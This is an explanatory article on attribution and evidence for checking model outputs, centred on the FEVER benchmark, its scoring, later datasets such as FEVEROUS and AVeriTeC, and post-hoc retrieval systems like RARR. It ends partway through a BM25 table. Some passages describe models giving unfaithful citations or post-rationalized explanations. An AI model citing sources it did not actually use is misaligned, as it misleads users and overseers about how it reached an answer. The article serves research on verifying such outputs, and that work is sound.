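# Supporting Evidence as an Aid for Checking Model Predictions, with FEVER as the Main Case

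## What supporting evidence can and cannot tell a user

Supporting evidence is text from an outside source that a person can read to check a model's output. An answer engine puts links under its answer, and a fact-verification system returns Wikipedia sentences along with its label. Both are meant to let the reader judge the output without trusting the model.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a language model that is asked "What is the diameter of the moon?" and answers "3,475 kilometers". Suppose a NASA fact sheet with the same figure appears under the answer. The fact sheet gives the user almost everything needed to check whether the answer is right, but it is almost no help in explaining why the model gave that answer. The model may have absorbed the number from thousands of web pages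 during training, copied it from a passage in its input, or made a lucky guess, and the fact sheet would look the same in each case.

According to *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), an accurate explanation of a scientific model describes what the model computes, while the reason to believe a prediction comes from the model's record of being right about the world. An astronomer who had checked ten thousand of the model's answers and found them reliable would have grounds to believe the next one without knowing how the model works. Most users have no such record. Supporting evidence is valuable to them because they can use it to check a single output, even from a model they know nothing about.

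### The terms

A *claim* is a statement that someone can check against sources, whether a person or a model wrote it. A fact-verification system gives each claim a *verdict*: supported, refuted, or not enough information. These are the labels in FEVER, the Wikipedia-based benchmark that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues introduced in *FEVER* (2018).

"Supported" is a weaker verdict than "true". Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, prefer it because in many cases the system never assesses the evidence itself. Most systems assume that some source, such as an encyclopedia, is trustworthy and check whether the claim is consistent with it. Augenstein (2021), in *Towards Explainable Fact Checking*, adds that if counter-evidence exists in a form the model cannot read, the model cannot detect that it is missing. A verdict therefore describes only how a claim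 relates to a particular set of documents. If the fact sheet misprinted the diameter, a claim that repeated the error would be labelled supported.

*Evidence* means passages or sentences from a source that count for or against a claim or prediction. A passage *supports* a claim when a reader may conclude from it that the claim is true. FEVER's annotators applied a version of this test by asking themselves whether the selected sentences alone gave them "strong reason to believe the claim is true".

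A *rationale* is the part of a model's input that someone offers as the basis of its prediction. Someone who presents a Wikipedia sentence as evidence is asserting something about the moon, while someone who presents the same sentence as a rationale is asserting that the model based its prediction on it. The second assertion can be false even when the sentence is true and relevant.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use *faithfulness* for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and *plausibility* for how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who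 sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, will take the explanation for the model's reasoning. The worst case may be a persuasive explanation that is unfaithful.

They also describe a thought experiment in which a system explains its outputs by highlighting words in the input. When the output is correct, it highlights random content words, and when the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users will make better decisions with this system because the sensible-looking highlights go with the correct outputs, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any output. An aid such as supporting evidence can therefore help a user check a prediction without explaining how the model made it.

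Supporting evidence can plausibly give some indication of whether a prediction is correct, even if nobody designed it to. A good source ought to contain more passages that support true claims than false ones, so support should be easier to find when the claim is true. This holds even if the model never processed the passages. Such evidence may be enough for someone who only has to accept or reject a verdict. In a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), users treated evidence as a central source of information and explanations mostly as a complement to it.

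Guo and colleagues therefore judge evidence by whether it helps produce a correct verdict, and a justification by whether it accurately reflects the model's reasoning, even when the verdict is wrong. They rate showing only the retrieved passages as a rather weak baseline for justification, because it leaves out how the system got from the passages to the verdict.

### Corroborative and contributive attribution

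Researchers have used the one word "attribution" for both jobs, which has not helped. Worledge and colleagues split it. *Corroborative* attribution points to a source that bears out an output, whatever produced the output. *Contributive* attribution points to a source that influenced the model to produce it. Both fit one definition, the attribution set:

A(Z, D, v, α) = {(z, s) | z ∈ Z, s ∈ D, v(z, s) ≥ α}

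Z is the set of things that need a source. Each member z is a tuple (x, y, i, j), where x is the input, y is the output, and i and j mark the start and end of the stretch of y that needs a source. In the moon example, x is the question, y is "3,475 kilometers", and i and j mark the start and end of the whole answer. A longer answer would give several members, one for each stretch that needs its own source. D is the domain, the collection of documents to search, and s is any one source in it. The evaluator v takes a pair (z, s) and returns a score for how well s serves as an attribution for z. A is the set of all pairs (z, s) that score at least α, the cutoff.

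The resulting set depends almost entirely on the evaluator v. A corroborative evaluator returns 1 if the source corroborates the output and 0 if it does not, so any cutoff above 0 and up to 1 gives the same set. "Corroborates" can still be defined in different ways. Under exact match, the source must contain the words of the answer, and a fact sheet that prints "3,475 km" would fail. Under textual entailment, the answer must follow from the source, and the same fact sheet would pass.

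This calculation does not involve the model. The evaluator compares the information in z with the information in s, and z contains only the question, the answer and two positions. If a different model gives the same answer to the same question, the set is identical and the fact sheet is just as good a check. This makes corroborative evidence convenient, because the user needs no access to the model and the evidence remains usable when the model changes. But because the set is the same for every model that could have given the answer, it cannot show how a particular model reached that answer.

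An empty set of supporting evidence can mean that the output is wrong or that the domain lacks the right document, as Worledge and colleagues note. A corroborative set of this kind also leaves out contradictions, so a page that gives the moon's diameter as 5,000 kilometers scores 0, the same as an unrelated page. Fact-checking needs another evaluator to find passages that contradict a claim, as FEVER's "refuted" label requires.

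A contributive evaluator takes the model, M, as a parameter. It scores from 0 to 1 how much a source mattered to M's output, by comparing M with a model trained on the same data without that source. One version compares the two models' loss, a measure of how badly each predicts the given output. Another compares their answers. Suppose that without some training document the model would have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers". The original answer doesn't follow from that, so under the second version the document contributed. If the model would have answered "3,475,000 meters", which means the same as the original answer, the document did not contribute. Retraining a large language model once per document is impractical, so the existing methods that Worledge and colleagues surveyed estimate the change in loss instead.

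Their definition limits contributive sources to training data, but the passages that a fact-verification system retrieves are in the model's input. An appendix to their paper extends the idea to these passages by asking what the model would have produced without them. From here on, "contributive" covers both cases. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea by removing parts of the input and measuring how the probability of the original response changes.

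They also describe a case where the two kinds of attribution give different results, in which a model misreads a fact in its input and produces a false statement. Suppose the input gives the moon's radius as 1,737 kilometers and the model reports this as the diameter. A search for corroboration may find nothing, since nothing in the input supports the answer. A contributive method should identify the line about the radius, and a reader who sees that line can spot the mistake. Knowing what the model used can therefore sometimes help a reader judge whether its answer is right, but corroborating evidence is much less helpful for working out what the model used.

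### Three orders of work

What a passage could reveal about the model depends heavily on when it entered the process.

The usual FEVER pipeline selects evidence before making a prediction. Thorne and colleagues' baseline finds likely Wikipedia pages, picks sentences from them, and then classifies the claim with those sentences as input. The sentences may therefore have caused the verdict, and someone with access to the system can remove or swap them and see what changes.

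A classifier can receive an evidence sentence before it predicts a label and still make almost no use of it. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) reports that, on FEVER, a model trained from scratch can learn the link between a claim's wording and its label almost perfectly but struggle to get the same signal from the evidence text.

Prior knowledge causes a different problem. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage that correctly states that a certain command works in version 1.x of pandas, a Python library for handling data. If the model already has this fact in its weights, removing the passage may change nothing, and the passage may get a contribution score near zero even though it supports the answer. The same would apply to the fact sheet if the model had learned the moon's diameter in training. A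 low score can therefore mean either that the passage was irrelevant or that it was redundant. Trinh and colleagues distinguish between the contribution of a passage's *text* and that of the *knowledge* it carries, and removing the passage measures only the contribution of the text.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that retrieve documents, write an answer from them, and then run a second, independent retrieval to find the citations. The passage shown to the user may therefore not be one the model had when it wrote the answer.

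When the model answers first and a search then looks for passages that bear on the answer, those passages are *post-hoc evidence* in the strict sense. Wallat and colleagues call citations of this kind unfaithful by design, because a passage that the search brought in after the answer cannot have caused it. The fact sheet may have been among the training documents, but finding it afterwards is no evidence that it influenced the model.

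None of this makes post-hoc evidence less useful for checking whether a prediction is correct. All a user can learn about the model from a single search is whether its output agrees with the source. Many searches would show how often its outputs agree, which would begin to establish a track record, but they would not explain how the model works.

In the strict sense, "post-hoc" means that the evidence itself comes after the prediction, but other papers use the term more widely. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, apply it to citations that a system adds or verifies after drafting an answer. *C²-Cite* (2026) also counts as post-hoc methods that trace a finished answer back to its sources through the model's internal signals, such as attention patterns. *Why do you think that?* (2020), which uses FEVER as an example, applies the term to techniques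 that identify which parts of the input mattered to a prediction. The methods described in these last two papers are applied after the prediction but look for what caused it, so they aim at contributive attribution.

A model can write its answer and its citations in a single pass, which Saxena and colleagues call generation-time citation. Wallat and colleagues treat such a citation as a kind of self-explanation, which may reflect what the model did but is not guaranteed to. They are concerned about *post-rationalization*, in which the model produces an answer from its weights and attaches a citation to a passage that fits. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" and cite a document that states Berlin is the capital. The document may have led to the answer, or the model may have answered "Berlin" regardless and matched the citation to it. The text is identical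 in both cases, so the reader cannot tell from the citation alone which one happened.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited document is among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. This is narrower than faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. A citation to the misread line about the moon's radius would accurately reflect what the model used, but it would fail Wallat and colleagues' requirement that the document support the statement.

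FEVER scores a system's evidence by its agreement with sentences that human annotators selected. This is a reasonable standard for corroboration, but it isn't designed to measure whether the evidence influenced the verdict. Systems usually retrieve the evidence before reaching a verdict, so it can look like a record of what they relied on, but the scoring doesn't test whether removing a sentence changes the verdict. If the retriever finds the right sentences and the classifier ignores them, guessing correctly from the wording of the claim, the system still gets full credit. Jacovi and Goldberg reject human gold labels as a test of faithfulness because such labels reflect what people think a model *should* do, and FEVER's annotations are labels of this kind.

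## How FEVER makes a system show its evidence

A team of 50 annotators wrote FEVER's claims, then checked them against Wikipedia to find the evidence. They produced 185,445 claims, while the datasets then in use for this task held only a few hundred, according to Thorne and colleagues.

### Writing the claims and marking the evidence

Thorne and colleagues gave annotators randomly chosen sentences from the introductory sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, as they stood in June 2017. From each sentence, an annotator wrote claims that each contained a single fact about the subject of the page. Annotators also saw the first sentence of every page that the original sentence linked to, and could use those facts in their claims. This was a compromise between claims that only reworded the original sentence, which would have been trivial to verify, and claims that drew on the annotator's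 general knowledge, which might have been impossible to verify from Wikipedia.

Annotators then altered the claims by paraphrasing them, negating them, making them more general or more specific, or replacing something in them with a similar or dissimilar thing. Some altered claims were still true, some were false, and some could no longer be checked against Wikipedia. Most annotators had trouble writing negations that did more than add "not", so the interface highlighted altered claims containing the word to discourage such negations. These habits matter because a model can use them to predict a verdict from the claim alone.

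In the second round, annotators saw a claim and knew which page it came from, but not which sentence. The screen showed them the introduction of that page and of every page linked from it, and they could add any other Wikipedia page by its address. They chose a verdict and, if it was "supported" or "refuted", marked the sentences needed to justify it. Thorne and colleagues advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. "Not enough information" was for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could settle.

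FEVER's guidelines required annotators to be cautious. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer wasn't enough to refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships. Annotators had to label the claim "not enough information" unless they found more explicit evidence, such as a sentence about Canada denying her citizenship.

Thorne and colleagues measured agreement on the verdicts by having five annotators label each of 7,506 claims. Fleiss' kappa was 0.6841, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They considered this encouraging because annotators had to find the evidence as well as judge it.

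To check the ordinary annotators' evidence, expert "super-annotators" took 1% of the data and searched the whole of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for every sentence that could serve as evidence. Nearly every sentence the ordinary annotators had marked was also in the experts' selections (95.42% precision), but they had missed more than a quarter of the sentences the experts found (72.36% recall). Some of what they missed was redundant. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", a super-annotator added 34 sentences, most of them entries from lists of his films.

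Thorne and colleagues also checked 227 examples themselves and found 91.2% correct. Only four had the wrong verdict. Most of the faulty annotations had the right verdict but insufficient evidence for it, which is a concern for anyone who wants to use the evidence as a check.

### From claim to verdict

The paper's example is the claim "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." A system receives only this sentence and has to find the evidence. Thorne and colleagues' baseline system does this in three steps.

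In the first step, document retrieval, the baseline compares the claim with Wikipedia pages using TF-IDF and keeps the five closest pages. TF-IDF gives more weight to words that are frequent in a page and rare elsewhere. The second step, sentence selection, ranks the sentences in those pages by a similar measure and keeps the top five. In the third step, a neural classifier takes the claim and the five sentences as input and assigns one of the three verdicts.

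Matching words is a crude way to find evidence because the claim may not contain the words that matter. The Rodney King claim does not include "Los Angeles", the name that connects the riots to the county. Evidence against false claims can be even harder to find. Thorne and colleagues give the example of "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", which a system could refute with the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island", although the claim does not mention Hawaii.

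Most of the baseline's trouble was in finding the evidence. On the development set, the five retrieved pages contained complete evidence for 55.30% of the claims that needed it, and the five selected sentences for only 44.22%. Given the annotators' own sentences instead, the classifier got 80.82% of verdicts right. Retrieving a hundred pages would have raised the coverage of pages to 86.59%, but the system would have had far more text to sort through. Too much text already reduced verdict accuracy, which fell from 52.09% to 41.57% without sentence selection, even though selection discards some of the evidence the classifier needs.

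Claims labelled "not enough information" caused a further difficulty because annotators had marked no evidence for them, so the classifier had no sentences to train on. Thorne and colleagues tried pairing these claims with random Wikipedia sentences, and also with sentences from the page closest to the claim. Training on random sentences gave the better classifier when the annotators' evidence was available (88.00% against 80.82%). In the full pipeline, however, it produced both the right verdict and the right evidence for 23.53% of claims, against 32.57% with sentences from the closest page. A real search returns sentences that are on topic but neither support nor refute the claim, and a classifier trained on obviously irrelevant sentences mistook them for support or refutation.

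### The FEVER score

The annotators' verdicts and evidence serve as the "gold" answers, the ones that scoring treats as correct. A gold evidence set is a minimal group of sentences that together support or refute the claim. One claim can have several such sets, because different sentences may establish the same fact. For each claim, the score is:

score = 1 if v̂ = v and (v = "not enough information", or G ⊆ S₅ for at least one gold set G); otherwise 0

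Here v is the gold verdict, v̂ is the system's verdict, and S₅ contains the first five sentences the system submitted. The FEVER score is the average over all claims. According to its notes, the organisers' scoring program, *fever scorer*, drops any sentences after the fifth, so a system has to put its best evidence first.

The condition G ⊆ S₅ means that the first five sentences must include every sentence of at least one gold set. Finding only one sentence of a two-sentence set earns no credit. Extra sentences don't lower the score unless they push a needed one past fifth place. For claims whose gold verdict is "not enough information", the right label earns the point without any evidence.

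The Rodney King claim has the gold verdict "supported" and a gold set of two sentences. One, from the page on the riots, places them in Los Angeles County, and the other, from the page on the county, states that it is the most populous in the USA. A system that answers "supported" and submits both sentences along with three irrelevant ones scores 1.

If the system answers "supported" but submits the riots sentence and four others from the same page, it scores 0. The verdict is right, but a reader could use those sentences to check only where the riots happened, not the county's population. If the system submits both gold sentences but answers "not enough information", it also scores 0 because the verdict is wrong. The exemption from evidence applies only when the gold verdict is "not enough information".

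Only about 17% of FEVER's claims need more than one sentence of evidence, and about 12% have evidence from more than one page. A system that can find only single sentences can therefore still do quite well.

### The 2018 results

On the original test set, the baseline scored 31.87% with the evidence requirement and 50.91% without it, so more than a third of its correct verdicts lacked the required evidence. The test set had equal numbers of all three verdicts, so a system that labelled every claim "not enough information" without searching for evidence would have scored 33.33%, slightly more than the baseline. Exempting that verdict from the evidence requirement is therefore a weakness, at least when scores are low.

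*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of the first public competition on the dataset, held in July 2018. The baseline scored 27.45% on the new test set. Nineteen of the 23 teams beat it, but only 15 beat the 33.33% that a system would get by answering "not enough info" to every claim. The winner, UNC-NLP, scored 64.21%, or 68.21% when only the verdict had to be right. The gap between these two measures had shrunk from 19 points to 4. UNC-NLP's system matched keywords from the claim against page titles, ranked the pages using page-view statistics, and used separate neural networks to pick the evidence sentences and give the verdict.

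The other leading entries show that returning extra sentences does little to lower the FEVER score. UCL Machine Reading Group came second with an evidence recall of 82.84% and a precision of only 22.16%, so most of the sentences it returned weren't in the gold evidence. Papelo came fourth, with a precision of 92.18% and a recall of 50.02%. A person checking a claim might well prefer Papelo's short lists, but the FEVER score is based on whether the five sentences include a complete set of evidence.

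These scores come from 2018 systems. They are useful for understanding the measure, but not for judging what current models can do.

### When the gold evidence is incomplete

A system can find good evidence and still score 0 because no annotator marked it. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 of the baseline's failed predictions and found that 21.85% contained valid evidence the annotators had missed. Better annotation might not have made all of these pass, since some may also have had the wrong verdict. The low recall of the gold evidence also matters less than it may seem, because a system needs only one complete set. If an annotator marked one of Akshay Kumar's films and missed thirty others, a system that finds the marked sentence still passes.

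The organisers of the shared task tried to fill some of the gaps after the competition. Volunteers from the teams, along with three organisers, judged evidence that systems had returned for claims those systems got wrong. By the time Thorne and colleagues published the results, this work had produced 1,003 annotations covering 618 claims. The volunteers found 308 new evidence sets, 280 of them single sentences, for claims that already had a verdict of "supported" or "refuted".

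They also found 87 claims labelled "not enough information" even though Wikipedia supports 44 of them and refutes the other 43. I think these errors are more serious than missing evidence sets. When an evidence set is missing, a good system may lose a point it should have had. When a claim is wrongly labelled "not enough information", a system that finds the evidence and reaches the right verdict scores 0, while a system that finds nothing scores 1. The share of such claims in the whole test set is probably lower than 87 in 618, because the organisers sampled more of the claims that many systems had failed.

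A FEVER score partly measures how closely a system's search resembles the annotators' search. A low score can mean that the system's evidence is bad or only that it differs from the annotators' evidence, and someone has to read it to find out which.

### Tables as well as text

FEVER's evidence consists only of sentences from the introductions of Wikipedia pages. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) extended the task to whole articles, including tables, lists and infoboxes. Its 87,026 claims average 25.3 tokens (roughly, words), compared with 9.4 in FEVER. One claim names the screenwriter of the film *Red Sundown* and the author of the story it was based on, and lists the author's pen names. Verifying it takes two table cells from the film's page and a sentence from the author's page.

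FEVEROUS uses almost the same scoring rule as FEVER, with a limit of five sentences and 25 table cells. Aly and colleagues left precision out of the score because their gold evidence was probably incomplete, and they did not want to penalise systems for returning valid evidence that annotators had missed. Unlike FEVER, FEVEROUS also requires evidence for "not enough information" claims. Annotators marked the most relevant evidence for these claims, and a system has to return it to get the point.

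They also changed what counts as a refutation by having annotators ask whether the claim would have misled them, given the evidence they had found. Under this test, the sentence about Shakira being a Colombian singer refutes "Shakira is Canadian". The same claim and evidence therefore get different verdicts in the two datasets. Neither verdict is obviously a mistake, so a user who sees "refuted" needs to know how strict the standard is.

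Annotators' agreement on the verdict was 0.65 overall and 0.92 on claims where they had chosen the same evidence, so most of their disagreement came from finding different evidence.

The baseline scored 0.18 on the test set. It retrieved complete evidence for only 29% of the claims, so its score would have stayed low even with a perfect classifier. A version limited to sentences scored 0.12, and one limited to tables scored 0.05. These 2021 figures are also out of date.

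### Real claims and evidence from the web

Researchers paid people to write the claims in FEVER and FEVEROUS. For *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) instead collected 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. The evidence comes from the open web and is presented as questions and answers, with a link to a source for each answer.

One claim in AVeriTeC is "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years." The answers give total emissions of 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 and 6,472.3 million in 2017, and an estimated 3.4% rise in carbon dioxide emissions in 2018. The verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". AVeriTeC adds this fourth label for claims on which sources disagree and for claims that are technically true but leave out important context.

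The annotation process tested whether someone could reach the verdict from the evidence instead of taking it on trust. After one annotator had written the questions and answers and chosen a verdict, another saw only the claim with those questions and answers and chose a verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and if they still differed, the researchers dropped the claim. So for every claim in the dataset, someone who had not seen the fact-checking article reached the same verdict from the evidence. When a second set of annotators redid the question-and-answer step for 100 claims, agreement on the verdict was 0.619 on a version of kappa suited to unbalanced labels.

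Annotators could use only documents published before the claim. Otherwise, a system might find a later article that debunked the claim. The rule doesn't fully prevent this, since search engines sometimes get publication dates wrong, and about 6% of the answers in the development set came from fact-checking sites.

FEVER's exact matching cannot work here, because countless web pages may contain the same fact in different words. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore replaced it with approximate matching:

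u = (1/|R|) · max Σ f(p, r) · X(p, r)

R is the set of gold question-answer pairs r. Each p is one of the first ten pairs the system submitted, and the sum runs over every combination of p and r. The function f measures how similar two pairs are using METEOR, which is based largely on matching words. X is 1 if p is matched with r and 0 if not, and the maximum is over all ways of matching them one to one. If f gave 1 for identical evidence and 0 for anything else, u would be the evidence recall from FEVER.

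A system gets credit for its verdict only if u is at least 0.25. Suppose a claim has two gold pairs, and the system's best matches for them score 0.4 and 0.2. Then u is 0.3 and the verdict counts. If the system submits only the pair that scored 0.4, the other gold pair adds nothing, u falls to 0.2, and even a correct verdict scores 0.

### The shared tasks since 2024

The first competition on AVeriTeC drew 21 submissions. In *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported that the team TUDA_MAI won with a score of 63%, compared with 11% for the baseline. The organisers supplied a "knowledge store" with an average of 955 web documents per claim so that teams would not have to pay for a commercial search engine.

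The 63% calls for caution. The organisers built the store with searches based on the gold questions and answers, and added the gold documents, so evidence is easier to find there than on the web. For some claims, the store also contained articles by human fact-checkers about those claims, which the organisers removed only afterwards.

The automatic evidence score had a correlation of only 0.005 with people's ratings of how well the competing systems' evidence covered the gold evidence. In one case, a system's evidence contradicted the gold evidence by giving different numbers, yet it scored highly because the wording was similar. Systems could also raise their scores slightly by submitting duplicates of the same question. The top teams also did well in the human ratings, so the ranking may be more trustworthy than the scores for individual claims.

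*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) replaced the word matching with a language model as judge, following *Ev2R* (2024). The judge splits the gold evidence into single facts and checks how many of them the system's evidence supports. A verdict counts only if this share is above one half. Word matching was a poor fit because two pieces of useful evidence can have few words in common. In the paper's example, one piece of evidence ranks South Africa ninth out of 53 African countries for alcohol consumption, and another gives its average consumption as 7.1 litres per person. Either may help to check a claim about how much South Africans drink.

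The new judge's scores correlated better with human ratings, at about 0.40 for coverage and 0.24 for relevance. But it still compares everything with the gold evidence, so a system that uses different but valid evidence can lose credit.

The 2025 competition also required systems to use models with publicly available weights, run on a single graphics card with 23 gigabytes of memory, and take no more than a minute per claim on average. The organisers wanted systems whose results others could reproduce and that fact-checkers with little money could afford. CTU AIC won with 33.17%, against 20.23% for the baseline. The models, the test claims and the evidence measure had all changed since the earlier result of 63%, so the lower score does not mean that fact-checking systems got worse.

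Accuracy scores look much higher when they count verdicts without requiring evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists a verdict accuracy of 75.2% on AVeriTeC's development set for HerO, the system that came second in 2024 with an official score of 57% on the test set. It also lists 53.2% for GPT-4o alone. But 61% of the claims in the development set are false, so answering "refuted" every time would score higher than GPT-4o. A verdict accuracy above 50% can sound respectable even if the system gives users no reason to believe any particular verdict.

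AVeriTeC is still used as test data, for instance in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). The most recent shared task instead covers claims that combine text with images. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 1,297 such claims, drawn from fact-checking articles. The evidence can include images, and a language model scores how much of the gold evidence a system has found. If a piece of gold evidence includes an image, the system's image must score at least 8 out of 10 for similarity, or the match doesn't count. A verdict counts only if the overall evidence score reaches 0.3.

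Six teams took part in the final test, and all of them beat the baseline's 0.1136. HUMANE won with 0.5455, followed by ADA-AGGR with 0.5369. HUMANE scored 0.65 on supported claims and 0.57 on refuted ones, but 0 on claims without enough evidence. Such claims made up only 6% of the test set, so a system could ignore them with little effect on its score. They matter more to users, because evidence ought to expose the error of giving a confident verdict on a claim that nobody can settle.

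The automatic judge was a weak substitute for a human reader. Its coverage scores correlated at 0.310 with human ratings, compared with 0.499 between human raters. The correlation was only 0.06 for HUMANE's evidence. HUMANE submitted only text, while the gold evidence sometimes included the claim's image, which human raters often considered unnecessary. HUMANE's winning score may therefore understate how useful its evidence was to a person checking the claim.

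## Finding evidence for and against a prediction already made

A FEVER system looks for evidence before giving a verdict. Someone reading a chatbot's answer has a finished answer and no evidence, but a separate program can then search for it. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on generating text with evidence. Among the approaches that use outside sources, 18% search after the model has written its text and 58% search before.

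Two papers set the pattern for searching for evidence after a model has produced its output. In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) built a system that searches the web for evidence about a finished text and then revises the text. In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) tested how often such a search finds a Wikipedia paragraph that supports a model's answer.

### From answer to evidence

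In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a model described India's 7th central pay commission, which reviewed the pay of government employees. The model named Justice Ashok Kumar Mathur as the commission's head and added that it "was created in 2014 and submitted its report in 2016", but the second date is wrong.

The program can first split the text into claims that make sense on their own. This text contains three: that Mathur headed the commission, that it began in 2014, and that it reported in 2016. The model had written "it" in the second sentence, so the program has to replace "it" with the commission's name before searching. Each extra claim requires another search, but without the split, a passage that confirms only the 2014 date can seem to confirm the whole sentence. Gao and colleagues scored whole sentences because, as they point out, there is no agreed definition of a single claim.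 RARR writes questions directly from the text, while FIDES, a later system described in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025), splits the text first.

Next, the program needs search queries. These can be the whole text, each sentence, or questions about the text, such as "When did the 7th central pay commission submit its report?" RARR prompts a language model three times to write questions that cover everything in the text, then pools the results. The questions covered every point in more than 80% of the 40 examples checked.

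Gao and colleagues scored the three kinds of query out of 100, combining how much of the revised text the evidence supports with how much of the original wording remains. On answers to factual questions, RARR's questions scored 68.1, single sentences 67.8 and the whole text 63.8. Sentences worked well partly because the web contained similar sentences. When the researchers removed Wikipedia from the search results, questions scored 64.3 and sentences 60.3. On answers from conversations, which contain many pronouns, questions scored 43.1 and sentences 32.6.

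The questions RARR generates can also leave out context from the original text. Given a news summary about John Doe, a man made homeless by a storm, RARR might generate the question "Where does John Doe live?" and retrieve results about a different John Doe.

Some claims need several queries in sequence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses the invented claim "The founder of Acme was born in France". Checking it takes three passages: one naming Mira as the founder, one giving her birthplace as Alder, and one placing Alder in France. A system can't search for Alder until it has retrieved the second passage. In the paper's set-up, a controller writes each new query based on earlier results. The model that judges the claim receives only the source passages, so a wrong guess made during the search can't be used as evidence.

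The next step is to retrieve and rerank evidence. A search over millions of pages has to be fast, so systems usually retrieve a rough list and then rerank the top of it with a slower, more accurate model. The reranker cannot recover a page that the first search missed. RARR takes five web pages per question from Google, cuts them into overlapping windows of four sentences, and scores each window with a neural relevance model.

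RARR keeps only the best window for each question, then shows the reader at most five. It picks the set A that maximises:

Cover(A) = Σᵢ max S(qᵢ, e), with the maximum over the snippets e in A

Here qᵢ is the i-th question and S is the relevance score. For the pay commission, a set with one good snippet on each of the three points scores higher than a set with three good snippets on the same point. This keeps the report short, but because only the most relevant snippet for each question counts, a slightly less relevant snippet that contradicts it adds nothing to the score.

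A short snippet is quicker to check than a page, but it can leave out a qualification made two sentences earlier. Most of the papers in Schreieder and colleagues' survey cite evidence that takes longer to read, with 43% citing whole documents and 40% citing paragraphs, while 12% cite single sentences.

### Show it, revise the answer, or report nothing

RARR found a snippet that gives November 19, 2015 as the date the pay commission submitted its report. The simplest option is to show this snippet next to the answer and let the reader spot the conflict. RARR goes further by prompting a model to check whether the text and the snippet imply the same answer to the question. If they don't, it uses another prompt to edit the text. Here it changed 2016 to 2015 and left the rest unchanged.

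Revision saves the reader work but can add errors. One text correctly stated that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. RARR found a page inviting people to watch the series on MeTV, which shows repeats, and changed NBC to MeTV. In another case, RARR corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers per hand from five to four but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five.

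Human raters found that 35.4% of the sentences in answers to factual questions by Google's PaLM model were fully supported before revision, and 43.4% were after. They judged that 90% of the revisions kept the original intent. EFEC, an older editor, reached 48.3% but kept the intent in only 16% of cases, often because it cut the text down to one sentence.

More than half the sentences therefore still lacked full support after RARR finished. RARR tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for, and a reader who sees five sources under the revised text could easily assume the program had checked all of it. Gao and colleagues recommend marking the unsupported parts.

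"No evidence found" is useful only if the reader knows how thoroughly the program searched. In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025), a web search returned nothing usable for 667 claims, partly because the researchers had excluded fact-checking sites and results containing words such as "debunk". Some true claims, such as Gao and colleagues' example "Video games require electricity", also have no good source because they are too obvious for anyone to write down.

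### Matching words and matching meanings

BM25 is a standard formula for the first, cheap search. It refines the TF-IDF weighting in FEVER's baseline, and it scores a passage d for a query q as follows:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L)]

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5))

The sum runs over the words t in the query. N is the number of passages in the collection and n(t) is the number that contain t, so IDF(t) is high for rare words. The count of t in the passage is f(t, d), |d| is the passage's length in words, and L is the average passage length. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and b controls how much a passage's length lowers its score. Common settings are k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75.

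Suppose a model has wrongly answered that the moon's diameter is 5,000 kilometers, and a program searches 1,000 passages with an average length of 10 words. "Moon" occurs in 50 of them, "diameter" in 10 and "5,000" in 20, which gives IDF values of 2.99, 4.56 and 3.89. Three of the passages score as follows:

| Passage | Query: "moon diameter" | Query: "moon diameter 5,000" |
|---|---|---|
| A. The diameter of the moon is 3,475 kilometers. | 8.22 | 8.22 |
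| B. The moon measures 3,475 kilometers from one side to the other. | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| C. With a diameter of 5,000 kilometers, the moon is bigger than Mercury. | 6.97 | 10.57 |

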